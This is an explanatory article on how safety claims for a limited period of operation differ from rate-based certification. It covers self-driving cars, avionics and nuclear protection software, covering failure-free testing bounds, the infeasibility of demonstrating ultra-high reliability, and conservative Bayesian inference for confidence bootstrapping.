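# Modest safety claims for a limited period of operation, and how they differ from full safety certification

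## What a claim about a short period says and what certification requires

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving car, usually operates on a small scale before large numbers of people depend on it. During that phase, its developers, regulators and insurers need some statement of how safe it is. They can make a claim about a limited amount of future operation, for instance that a test fleet will probably cause no accident in the coming year, or a claim about frequency, for instance that the system kills fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Full safety certification requires the claim about frequency. The claim about a limited period is easier to justify but much weaker.

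According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving subsidiary, has more than 4,000 robotaxis in 15 American cities, and by the end of June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. A safety claim for a limited period could address whether this fleet will cause a death in the next twelve months, while full certification would have to address whether its death rate is low enough for millions of such cars to replace human drivers. Answering either question can leave the other unanswered. Clubic reports that Waymo still doesn't have enough mileage to separate fatal crashes from other serious ones in its statistics.

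### The terms

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use the word *mishap* for whatever harmful event a claim is about, which can be a fatal crash, any crash, or a breach of a safety limit that hurts nobody. Safety engineers would generally like to count near-accidents too, but the logs often include only serious accidents. A claim has to state which kind of mishap it covers, because a fleet that will very probably have no fatal crashes this year may be almost certain to have a minor one.

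A *demand* is one unit of operation in which the system can succeed or fail, such as a trip, a mile, or one call for a nuclear reactor's protection system to shut the reactor down. The *probability of failure on demand*, or pfd, is the chance of a mishap on a single demand. For a given system in given conditions, the pfd is fixed but unknown. It depends on the *operational profile*, the mix of conditions such as roads, weather and traffic that the system meets in use, so summer driving is a poor guide to the pfd in winter.

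A *rate claim* is a claim that the probability of a mishap per mile, hour or demand is below a stated bound. A *period claim* is a claim that, with a stated probability, no mishap will occur over a stated amount of future operation. Bishop and colleagues give the example of a 90% probability that a fleet of cars will have no accident due to its self-driving functions over the next year. A regulator could use such a claim to decide whether to permit that year of driving, and an insurer could use it to set a premium.

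Since the pfd is unknown, an assessor describes it with probabilities. The *prior* probability of a statement about the pfd is the assessor's degree of belief in it before operation begins, and the *posterior* probability is the degree of belief after seeing the operating record. To get the posterior using Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each possible pfd by the chance that a system with that pfd would have produced the observed record, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. A record without failures shifts probability from high values of the pfd to low ones.

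### Two meanings of "confidence"

Engineers use the word "confidence" in both kinds of claim, but with different meanings. In a rate claim, it is the degree of belief that a bound holds, such as 99% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. In a period claim, it is the probability of getting through the period without a failure, such as 99% confidence that the next 46 demands will all succeed.

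*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a handbook for software suppliers to the European Space Agency, gives the example of a program that has passed 4,602 independent test runs without a failure. An assessor who initially considered all values of the program's probability of failure on demand (pfd) equally likely can now be 99% confident that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000. For the same assessor, the probability that the program survives the next 46 demands is 99%, but it is about 90% for the next 500 and about 82% for the next 1,000. The probability of survival falls as the planned period gets longer, while confidence in the bound stays at 99%.

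The bound alone is not enough to calculate the probability of survival. A 99% belief that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000 leaves 1% of belief for values anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and certain failure, and the bound doesn't specify how that 1% is spread. Strigini and Littlewood therefore call it dangerously misleading to treat the pfd as if it were 1 in 1,000. This shortcut can also be too pessimistic. A program with a pfd of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, compared with the 82% above, which is higher because most of the assessor's posterior belief lies at much smaller values. Bishop and colleagues object to the shortcut for this second reason, since a prediction from the bound ignores the possibility that the system has no dangerous design fault.

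### The formula that connects them

Suppose the pfd is p on every demand and the demands are independent. The system gets through one demand with probability 1 − p, and through T demands with probability

P(no mishap in T demands) = (1 − p)^T ≈ e^(−pT).

The approximation is close whenever p is small. The chance of no mishaps then depends only on pT, the expected number of mishaps. It is 99% when pT is 0.01, 90% when pT is 0.1, and 37% when pT is 1. Miles of driving are not strictly independent, since neighbouring miles share a road and its weather, but Bishop and colleagues consider independence a tolerable approximation as long as mishaps are rare.

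The formula also works backwards, from a clean record to a bound on the rate. For a system that has failed a few times, an assessor can divide the number of failures by the number of demands. For a system that has never failed this gives zero, which is probably too good to be true. The assessor looks instead for a pfd, call it b, so high that a system with that pfd would have had only a 5% chance of getting through all n demands. Setting (1 − b)^n equal to 0.05 gives bn ≈ 3, hence

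b ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 3/n after n demands without a failure. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, so a bound of 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,600 tests without a failure. The bound is not an estimate of the true pfd, since a flawless system would produce the same record and get the same bound.

### One million miles without a death

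For cars, the usual benchmark is the human driver. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, estimates 36,640 deaths on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. The first-half rate can be lower than the full-year rate, as it was in 2025 (1.05 against 1.10), so about 1 death per 100 million miles is a fair round figure.

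The national average is a rough benchmark, since state figures for 2025 range from 0.47 in Rhode Island to 1.59 in New Mexico. It also includes drunk and reckless drivers, and Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, notes that some people want a target 10 to 100 times stricter for that reason. The official count covers everyone who dies within 30 days of a crash, including pedestrians, regardless of who was at fault, whereas the period claim quoted earlier covers only accidents due to the self-driving functions. Anyone comparing the two must first decide which deaths to count.

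Suppose a new type of car has driven one million miles and killed nobody. Strigini asks how anyone could tell from this whether it would kill fewer than one person per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is 3 per million miles, or 300 per 100 million, which is about 300 times the human benchmark. The cars would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to lower the bound to the benchmark (275 million in the calculation that Bishop and colleagues cite).

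A period claim fares much better on the same million miles. To make one, an assessor needs a prior, and the simplest for illustration is the uniform prior, which treats every pfd between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaging the survival formula over the resulting posterior, as Strigini and Littlewood do, gives a short expression. After n demands without a mishap, the probability of T more is approximately

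n/(n + T).

With n at one million miles, the probability of no death in the next 100,000 miles is 1,000,000/1,100,000, or about 91%. For the next 10 billion miles it is about 0.01%. Under the same posterior, the probability that the car is at least as safe as the human average is only about 1%. So an assessor with this prior could be about 91% confident that a modest extension of the trial would pass without a death, but only about 1% confident that the car meets the standard for general use.

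Nobody should hold this prior about a real car, because it implies a 50% chance that the car kills someone on more than half of the miles it drives and a one in 100 million chance that it matches human drivers. An assessor with good grounds for trusting the design before the first mile would reach higher figures for both claims. How much higher depends on beliefs that are hard to justify in detail. Conservative Bayesian inference is meant to handle this difficulty by fixing only a few prior beliefs and taking the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

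### A dangerous car in a short trial

If a car's fatality rate is known, the survival formula gives its chance of completing a pilot without a death, and no prior is needed. No regulator would allow general use of a car with one death per million miles, which is 100 times the human average. In a 10,000-mile pilot, however, that car's expected number of deaths is 0.01, so it has a 99% chance of finishing without one.

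| True deaths per 100 million miles | Chance of no death in 10,000 miles | Chance of no death in 1 million miles | Expected deaths in 10 billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (about the human average) | 99.99% | 99% | 100 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 99% | 37% | 10,000 |
| 300 | 97% | 5% | 30,000 |

After 10,000 miles without a death, the cars are nearly indistinguishable. Even a million miles without a death would barely help distinguish a car at the human average from one ten times worse, since both would probably achieve this. The car with 300 deaths per 100 million miles has a 5% chance of completing a million miles without a death, which matches the rule of three.

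A claim about a short period can therefore be true of an unacceptable system. For a pilot of 10,000 miles, "a 90% probability of no death" holds for any car up to roughly 1,000 times as deadly as the average human driver. The claim is still useful to the person who has to approve the pilot. If the car is 100 times worse than human drivers, the pilot exposes the public to about a 1% risk of a death, which an authority may or may not find tolerable. But a successful pilot does not show that the car is fit for sale.

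### Why mass use needs a rate claim

A million cars that each drive 10,000 miles a year cover 10 billion miles in total. US drivers cover about that distance in little more than a day, based on NHTSA's mileage figures. Over 10 billion miles, cars that exactly matched the human benchmark would kill about 100 people. The chance that they would kill nobody is e^(−100), which is effectively zero, so a claim of no deaths would be false even for a car that society had decided to accept. At this scale, a regulator wants to know how many deaths to expect, which depends on the fatality rate.

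The formula depends on miles driven rather than time, so a one-year claim can be easy or hard to meet depending on how far the fleet drives. Waymo's robotaxis drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or about 200 million a year at that pace. At the human benchmark of one death per 100 million miles, a fleet driving that far would average two deaths a year and have about a 14% chance of a year with none. To have a 90% chance of a year without a death, its cars would need about one twentieth of the human death rate. (Waymo's cars keep to city streets, so the national average is only a loose comparison.) The 90% claim is easier to meet than the human benchmark if the fleet drives less than about 10 million miles in the period, and harder if it drives more.

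Bishop and colleagues describe the same turning point for a car that just meets its target. If the target is one mishap in 100 million miles, the car has a 10% chance of at least one mishap in its first 10 million miles and a 50% chance by about 70 million. An early fatal mishap could mean that the car is acceptable and had bad luck, or that it is ten times worse than required and had been lucky until then.

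Civil aviation certification rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the entire operational life of an aircraft type. Regulators turn this requirement for a whole period into a rate, a probability of at most 10^(−9) per flight hour. If all the aircraft of a type together fly 100 million hours, that rate means 0.1 expected catastrophic failures and a 90% chance of none. A claim about a test fleet's next year has the same form and differs only in covering much less operation, so a higher failure rate is tolerable. For self-driving cars, Strigini holds that nobody can have a strong guarantee of at most one death per 100 million miles for the whole lifetime of a model's fleet. He proposes asking instead how confident one can be of no deaths, or few enough, over a reasonable period of future operation.

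## Why test operation cannot certify a system before mass use

Operating a system for a while and counting its mishaps may not support the rate claim a regulator needs to approve it for mass use. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that no practical amount of testing before release can support such a claim for the strictest requirements. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion about software for uses such as aircraft control in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Kalra and Paddock made a similar case about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the American research institute RAND.

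The argument assumes the best case for testing, in which the system never changes, the test conditions match those of later use, and every mishap is noticed. If testing can't support the claim even then, it can't support it for a car whose software keeps changing. Littlewood and Strigini call requirements at this level *ultra-high*. Bishop and colleagues explain the term to mean that a system could be worse than required and still pass any affordable amount of testing.

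### How long a failure-free test must be

The rule of three gives the bound that a clean record supports. A tester who starts from a required bound p needs the reverse, the number n of mishap-free demands that would support it. For a required confidence C, a system with a pfd of exactly p may have only a 1 − C chance of passing the test:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − C.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the length of the test:

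n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, n is about 3/p at 95% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99% lengthens the test by about half, whereas making p ten times smaller makes the test ten times as long. The confidence level C means that testing a system whose failure probability is p would produce at least one failure with probability C or higher. An assessor needs a prior to turn C into a degree of belief about the system.

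Kalra and Paddock put the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles, into this formula. With p = 1.09 × 10^(−8) and C = 95%, the cars must drive 275 million miles without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars that never stopped and averaged 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year and need about 12.5 years. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence when they test components, which would reduce the required distance to about 64 million miles, or three years of driving.

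These figures are minimums. A single death during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Many good cars would also fail the test. A car as safe as the average human driver would fail 95% of the time, a car twice as safe would fail 78% of the time, and a car ten times as safe would fail about a quarter of the time.

### What the 8.8 billion miles are for

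Kalra and Paddock's figure of 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet, is the distance needed to estimate the death rate. To do that, an assessor has to observe some deaths and divide their number by the distance driven. The 275 million miles would show only that the rate is below a bound, not how far below.

The precision of this estimate depends on the number of deaths. If an assessor counts x rare, independent events, the typical random error in the count is √x, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96√x to either side, or 1.96/√x as a fraction of the count. For that fraction to be 20%, x must be (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles for the expected number of deaths to reach 96.

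Kalra and Paddock also calculate how far the cars would have to drive to show that they are better than human drivers, assuming they really are 20% better. This calculation requires 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock repeat all three calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

| Aim of the test (years for 100 cars) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
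|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, if no mishap occurs | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Detect a 20% improvement on human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

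For a 5% improvement in the death rate, the last test would take 215 billion miles and nearly 10,000 years. All these calculations treat the human rate as exactly known and constant, although it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 between 1994 and 2013. Allowing for uncertainty in that rate would make the comparison with human drivers take even longer.

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles, which is more than any distance in the injury and crash columns and close to the smallest distance for deaths. But its cars were already operating on public roads without a driver when they covered those miles. In a mailing-list message reproduced in Chambers's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Strigini writes that Kalra and Paddock consider how to justify mass operation beforehand, which differs from looking back on a vehicle that has already operated on a large scale. A correspondent on the same list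 objected that a fleet of 100 cars is unrealistically small.

### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

Test operation would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show, with 95% confidence, that a system meets civil aviation's bound of 10^(−9) catastrophic failures per flight hour. Ten aircraft flying day and night would take about 34,000 years to accumulate those hours.

Butler and Finelli consider a system with a failure probability of 10^(−9) over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than 10^(−9) per hour. They calculate that a tester running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. They add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a test rarely includes more than ten copies. Even after that wait, a single failure would give only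 a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini reject the argument that the requirement must be absurd if nobody can check it. Even at the required failure rate, a large fleet has the roughly 10% lifetime chance of a catastrophic failure calculated earlier, and the system is only one of many on board that could cause a crash.

Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that probabilities apply to software even though a program with a design fault fails every time it meets the input that triggers the fault. Nobody knows when the aircraft will next encounter such an input, so the time of the next failure is uncertain. His argument answers those who respond that probabilities don't apply to software because such faults are deterministic.

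Faster testing helps some systems, because the evidence depends on the number of independent demands. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a computer that handles one input a day in service, but only needs a tenth of a second per input in the laboratory, could complete an ultra-high reliability test in little more than a year. A flight-control computer already handles ten or more inputs every second in service, so its testing can't be sped up much. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulation itself and the test oracle, the mechanism that decides whether each output was correct.

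### How little a successful test adds to prior belief

So far the tester has relied on the test alone, but developers take many precautions before a car or an airliner first moves, so an assessor already has reasons to trust it by then. Littlewood and Strigini therefore take a Bayesian approach and ask how much a successful test should change the assessor's confidence.

If an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, the expression used earlier for the million miles gives a system that has passed a failure-free test a 50% chance of running for the same length of time again without failure. To have a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours, the assessor must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours.

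Next they consider an assessor with real prior beliefs. The requirement is an even chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. They describe the prior with a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters a and b, for which the probability of surviving t more hours after t₀ hours without a failure is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a.

Some priors lead an assessor, after 1,000 successful hours of testing, to give the system exactly a 50% chance of surviving a million hours. With one of them, the assessor already put that chance at 45.8% before the test. With another, the figure was 49.9%, so the test added only a tenth of a percentage point. An assessor who is this confident after the test must have been almost as confident before it.

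These examples depend on the chosen priors, but Bayes' theorem sets a limit for any prior. For any claim about the system,

P(claim, given a pass) ≤ P(claim) / P(pass),

where both probabilities on the right are those held before the test. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that an aircraft will complete its test flights without a catastrophic failure, and 50% sure that it meets the 10^(−9) requirement. A successful test can raise the 50% to at most 50.5%. For the test to raise it much further, the assessor would need serious doubts about whether the aircraft would survive the test. A gamma prior with a 50% chance of passing the 1,000-hour test and a 25% chance of surviving a million hours does allow the second figure to double. But nobody should let a crew take off in an aircraft with those odds.

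In the message that Chambers reproduces, Strigini writes that in aviation, operation before certification "added almost nothing" to what one could already claim. Cars are a slightly easier case. In one calculation that Bishop and colleagues report, strong prior confidence can reduce the test driving needed from 275 million miles to 69 million.

The prior confidence must then come from evidence other than test operation, and Littlewood and Strigini find the usual sources too weak for ultra-high claims. One source is the track record of the development method. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, leaving a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even this estimate is optimistic, because "success" here means that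 the product really was ultra-reliable, and few companies have records that could show it. Another source is a mathematical proof that the program is correct. The proof covers a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones, and the proof itself may contain a mistake.

Fixing faults during testing also brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the expected time to the next failure less than fourfold. Testers fix the most frequent faults early, which leaves faults that rarely appear. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each show up only once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extended the trend of one experimental program down to the aviation requirement and found that the tester would need to remove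 23 faults, the last of which would take about 340,000 years to find. Every repair can also introduce a new fault, so Littlewood considers it prudent to count only the failure-free operation since the last repair.

### Why redundant versions do not solve the problem

Engineers build very reliable hardware by duplicating less reliable parts. If the copies have separate housings and power supplies, engineers can reasonably assume that they fail independently, so the chance of two failing together is the product of two small probabilities. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and to use the output that most versions agree on.

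Butler and Finelli show why the arithmetic is attractive. Suppose each of three versions has a one in a million chance of a wrong output on a single run. A tester can check this with about 3 million runs, which take 35 days at one run per second. The system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at once. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is about 3p², or 3 × 10^(−12) per run, which is about 10^(−8) per hour at 3,600 runs an hour. About a month of testing therefore appears to establish a failure rate that would otherwise take tens of thousands of years to establish.

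The calculation depends entirely on the versions failing independently. Without independence, the failure probability for the same hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. The chance that two particular versions fail together can never exceed the chance that the system fails, so if a system meets an ultra-high reliability requirement, these joint failures must be at least as rare as system failures. An assessor who can't assume they are that rare must measure how often they happen, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

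A long test can also make versions seem independent when they are not. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two particular versions fail together once in 10 million hours, perhaps because both teams misunderstood the same requirement. A century of testing would have about a 92% chance of revealing no joint failure. An assessor who concluded from this that the versions were independent would estimate the system's failure rate at 3 × 10^(−10) per hour, but the true rate would be over 300 times higher.

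Experimental evidence suggests that separately written versions of ordinary programs don't fail independently. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. One explanation, from Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so if one version fails on an input, the input is probably hard and other versions are more likely to fail on it too. Littlewood and Strigini still accept that several versions are usually more reliable than one. The experiment can't settle whether ultra-reliable versions fail independently, since they would fail too rarely for anyone to observe. Butler and Finelli conclude that no experiment can confirm independence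 at the level of reliability that matters, though an experiment can refute it.

Self-driving cars often have a comparable safeguard, a separate safety monitor that looks for hazards and intervenes. Bishop and colleagues point out that a monitor doesn't reduce the effort needed for a statistical demonstration, because how well it works depends on the particular car it monitors.

### What certifiers accept instead

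Aviation authorities still certify airliners. The 10^(−9) requirement remains in the current American and European rules, but according to Bishop and colleagues, Western regulators don't ask for statistical evidence that software and other complex designs meet it. They accept evidence that the developer followed high-quality practices, such as those in the joint guidelines DO-178C and ED-12C. An earlier edition of the guidelines, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, explained that available methods for estimating the probability of software errors "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". *Design for validation* reports that when the British authority certified the Airbus A320, its head of avionics, Brian Perry, conceded that there were limits to what the authority could establish about the software "to a fully verifiable level".

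Compliance with DO-178C does not prove the software's failure rate. It shows that the developer planned, reviewed and tested the software in the prescribed way, but nobody has established how often software built that way fails. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry had spent twenty years without collecting the data that could answer this, including how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They also note that good practice aims to avoid and remove faults. Any evidence it provides is therefore that the software may have no dangerous fault, rather than that its failure rate is below a particular number.

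Strigini argues that the good record of airliners does not justify the approach. Most large types have turned out to have low accident rates, but the authority has to decide about a new type, which could be one of the rare ones that kill many passengers before engineers correct the design.

Some engineers conclude from the impossibility of testing that they should abandon probabilities for design faults, either because they regard the numbers as self-deception or because they think the argument vindicates DO-178. Littlewood and Strigini answer that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must believe that it leads to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about frequency. They also consider the calculation useful if it shows little ground for confidence before deployment.

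The British nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, asks for a safety argument in two parts. Bishop and colleagues list these as "production excellence", the quality of development, and "independent confidence-building measures", which include statistical testing. The testing is feasible because the individual systems usually have less extreme targets. According to Littlewood, the software-based primary protection system at the Sizewell B power station needed a pfd of 10^(−3), and it went through extensive statistical testing, although only after licensing. Demonstrating such a pfd at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 failure-free demands. British guidance from 1991 ruled out assuming a pfd better than 10^(−4) for any safety-critical software. Demonstrating 10^(−4) at the same confidence would take about 30,000 failure-free demands.

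Meeting a modest target for each system does not show how safe the systems are in combination. Littlewood and Strigini put the required failure probability for Sizewell B's protection system at 10^(−7), which is 10,000 times stricter than the target for its software. Other layers of protection have to make up the difference, and multiplying the layers' failure probabilities is valid only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant programs applies here too, though it is weaker when the layers use different technologies. The test demands must also resemble real emergencies, which a plant rarely experiences. The requirement for the protection system of the UK EPR, a later British reactor design, was 10^(−9) per demand, which puts that system as a whole as far beyond statistical testing as an airliner.

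Readers have often credited Littlewood and Strigini with proposing a universal limit of 10^(−4) or 10^(−5) on what anyone can demonstrate. They deny this, since the limit depends on the system and on the evidence that someone can feasibly collect. A protection system with a few lines of code is a very different case from a national air traffic control network.

For systems whose requirements remain beyond what tests can demonstrate, Butler and Finelli see a "terrible bind" in which society must either relax the requirement to a level that can be tested or give up on measuring whether the system meets it. Kalra and Paddock recommend adding simulation and other methods to test-driving, but expect uncertainty to remain, so they also propose pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini include the option of a less strict requirement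 early in a system's operating life. They regard that as a political decision about acceptable risk, and prefer it to claiming more than the technical evidence supports.

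## How a modest claim about a limited period can be justified

If society accepts a less strict requirement early in a system's life, someone still has to work out how much early operation the evidence supports. Bishop and colleagues proposed a method for self-driving cars in October 2021 and expanded it in their 2022 conference paper. An assessor works out the probability that a claim about a limited period is true, and if it is high enough, the system may run for that period. Each period without a mishap helps justify a longer one, a cycle Bishop and colleagues call "confidence bootstrapping". Developers already introduce new systems this way, but intuition is a poor guide to how much a record without mishaps should count.

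Bishop and colleagues mainly want to know the chance of a period without mishaps, and use the probability of failure on demand (pfd) only to calculate it. Their approach suits an authority that permits a trial only if harm is unlikely, or a manufacturer that fears one early accident would put buyers off a new model. A company that pays compensation after every accident may care more about how many accidents to expect, which requires a different calculation.

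Test driving alone cannot establish the probability, so the method starts from a prior belief about the system. It is hard to use such a belief without claiming more than the evidence supports.

### One prior belief instead of a full distribution

A textbook Bayesian calculation needs a prior probability for every possible range of the pfd, so the assessor would have to turn facts about the staff, the development process and the checks on the code into a complete probability distribution. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, doubt that experts can do this accurately. People judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in safety-critical software has seen few products and rarely finds out how reliable the good ones were.

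Some assessors choose a probability distribution for the pfd (probability of failure on demand) that looks cautious but can lead to an overly optimistic claim. Suppose an assessor gives a system a 50% chance of being fault-free and, in case it is faulty, treats all values of the pfd as equally likely. A faulty system would then fail on half of its demands on average, and most faulty systems would fail almost at once. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the assessor is therefore nearly sure that the system is fault-free and gives it a 99.95% chance of handling the next 1,000. An assessor who starts with the same 50% but assumes nothing about the pfd of a faulty system can guarantee only about an 83% chance.

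Conservative Bayesian inference, or CBI, removes the need to choose a curve. It has four steps:

1. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that they can defend, such as a 90% probability that the system is fault-free.
2. They consider every prior distribution that agrees with those beliefs, however odd the rest of it looks.
3. They update each distribution on the operating record with Bayes' theorem, and calculate the probability of no mishap in the planned period.
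4. They report the lowest probability that results.

Nobody can check infinitely many distributions one by one, so the method depends on a proof that identifies the worst of them. The assessor need not believe in that worst distribution. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assessor's beliefs are those stated at the start, and that the worst distribution is consistent with those beliefs but is only a pessimistic reading of the evidence.

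In the simplest version, the assessor states a single belief, the prior probability P that the pfd is zero. This belief covers only design faults in the self-driving function that could cause the mishap, and Bishop and colleagues exclude physical breakdowns and reckless driving by others. P expresses uncertainty about the pfd, and Strigini (2023) notes that people who accept that "safe" means a low probability of accidents may still be uneasy about being uncertain of that probability. Justifying a particular value of P is a separate problem.

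A fault-free system never fails, so if a system has probability P of being fault-free, the probability of no mishap is at least P for any length of operation. Strigini and Povyakalo give the example of a system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime. To be 90% sure of no accident, an assessor could show either that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most 1 in 100,000 or that it has a 90% probability of being fault-free. The probability of being fault-free also stays the same if the system moves to a place where the same demands arrive in different proportions, whereas the pfd would change.

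By this reasoning, 90% confidence that an aircraft's software has no catastrophic fault would satisfy the rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the life of the aircraft type. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that this would be enough in practice. In the remaining 10% of cases, the software might fail on one flight in 100, which would seem unacceptable. There must also be evidence that even faulty software would not fail too often, and a record of operation without failures can provide it.

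### The least favourable faulty system

Suppose the system has completed n demands without a mishap and is planned to run for T more. Let r = T/n, so r = 5 means the system is planned to handle five times as many demands as it has completed. The assessor assigns prior probability P to the pfd being zero. The remaining 1 − P is the probability that the system is faulty, and CBI allows any distribution of it over pfds between 0 and 1.

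The first part of the proof shows that the worst distribution puts all of this remaining belief on a single pfd. Take any spread of faulty systems. Each has some chance s of getting through the first n demands, and its chance of getting through both periods is s^(1+r). Now replace the whole spread with one pfd, y, whose chance of getting through the first n demands equals the average of s. Call this chance u:

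u = (1 − y)^n.

The replacement leaves the probability of the observed record unchanged. It can lower the probability of surviving both periods but cannot raise it, because a curve such as s^6 bends upwards, so the average of the sixth powers is at least the sixth power of the average. For example, chances of 0.40 and 0.98 average 0.69. Their sixth powers average about 0.44, whereas 0.69 to the sixth power is about 0.11. A spread of faulty systems includes some fairly good ones that would probably continue without failure, and using a single pfd leaves them out. Strigini and Povyakalo prove the general case with Hölder's inequality, a standard result about averages of powers.

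With only two possibilities left, Bayes' theorem gives the probability of no mishap in the next T demands as the chance of surviving both periods divided by the chance of surviving the first:

C = [P + (1 − P)u^(1+r)] / [P + (1 − P)u].

The assessor doesn't know y, and therefore doesn't know u, so the second part of the proof looks for the value of u that makes C smallest. If u is close to 0, the faulty system would almost certainly have failed already, so the clean record nearly rules it out and C is close to 1. If u is 1, the faulty system never fails either, and C is again 1. The minimum lies between. At that point a tiny change in u must change the top and bottom of the fraction in the ratio C, or C would still be moving. The top changes at the rate (1 − P)(1 + r)u^r and the bottom at the rate 1 − P, so at the minimum

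C = (1 + r)u^r.

Setting the two expressions for C equal determines u and therefore the guaranteed probability. Salako and Muhammad later proved a more general theorem that allows for several prior beliefs and for past failures. For a record without failures, the theorem gives the same condition, and they recover the 2013 result as a special case.

### Five times as much operation, with 90% prior confidence

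Suppose an assessor was 90% sure beforehand that the system was fault-free (P = 0.9), and the next period is five times as long as the record (r = 5). The two expressions agree when u is about 0.69, which gives C of about 0.94. The assessor can therefore guarantee a 94% probability of no mishap over the next period.

The 94% figure is based on a faulty system that had a 69% chance of getting this far without a mishap, but has only a 16% chance of getting through the coming period without one. If the record is one million kilometres, this means a car that has one mishap every 2.7 million kilometres on average. The clean record lowers the probability that the car is faulty only from 10% to 7.1%. The 94% is the sum of 92.9%, for a fault-free car, and 16% of 7.1%, for a faulty car that has no mishap in the coming period.

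Any other faulty system would give a higher figure, as the following calculations show for the same P and r.

| Expected mishaps so far, if the system is faulty | Chance that it has a clean record | Chance that it then stays clean for five times as long | Overall probability of no mishap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 61% | 96.4% |
| 0.37 (worst case) | 69% | 16% | 94.0% |
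| 1 | 37% | 0.7% | 96.1% |
| 3 | 5% | nearly 0% | 99.4% |

The dangerous case is a system reliable enough to have survived so far but likely to fail in the next period. A much worse system would probably have failed already, and a much better one would probably last through the next period.

The worst case depends on the claim. The longer the future period, the smaller the worst-case pfd, so an assessor cannot reuse the distribution from one calculation in another. Nor is the 92.9% above a guaranteed probability that the system is fault-free. For that claim, the worst faulty system has a pfd so small that its faults could not have shown up in the record, and the guaranteed probability stays at 90% however long the record becomes. Strigini and Povyakalo warn against this mistake, and Salako and Muhammad make the general point that CBI is conservative only for the claim in question.

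### How far ahead a clean record reaches

Bishop and colleagues reverse the calculation to find the *confidence horizon*, the length of the longest future period for which the assessor can guarantee the probability of no mishap that a decision maker requires. Since C depends on n and T only through their ratio, the horizon is a fixed multiple of past operation, and it lengthens with every demand that passes without a mishap.

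The prior confidence needed for a given horizon follows from the same two equations. These are some of the values that Bishop and colleagues calculate:

| Horizon as a multiple of past operation | P needed for 90% probability of no mishap | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.9% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 72% | 93% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
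| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
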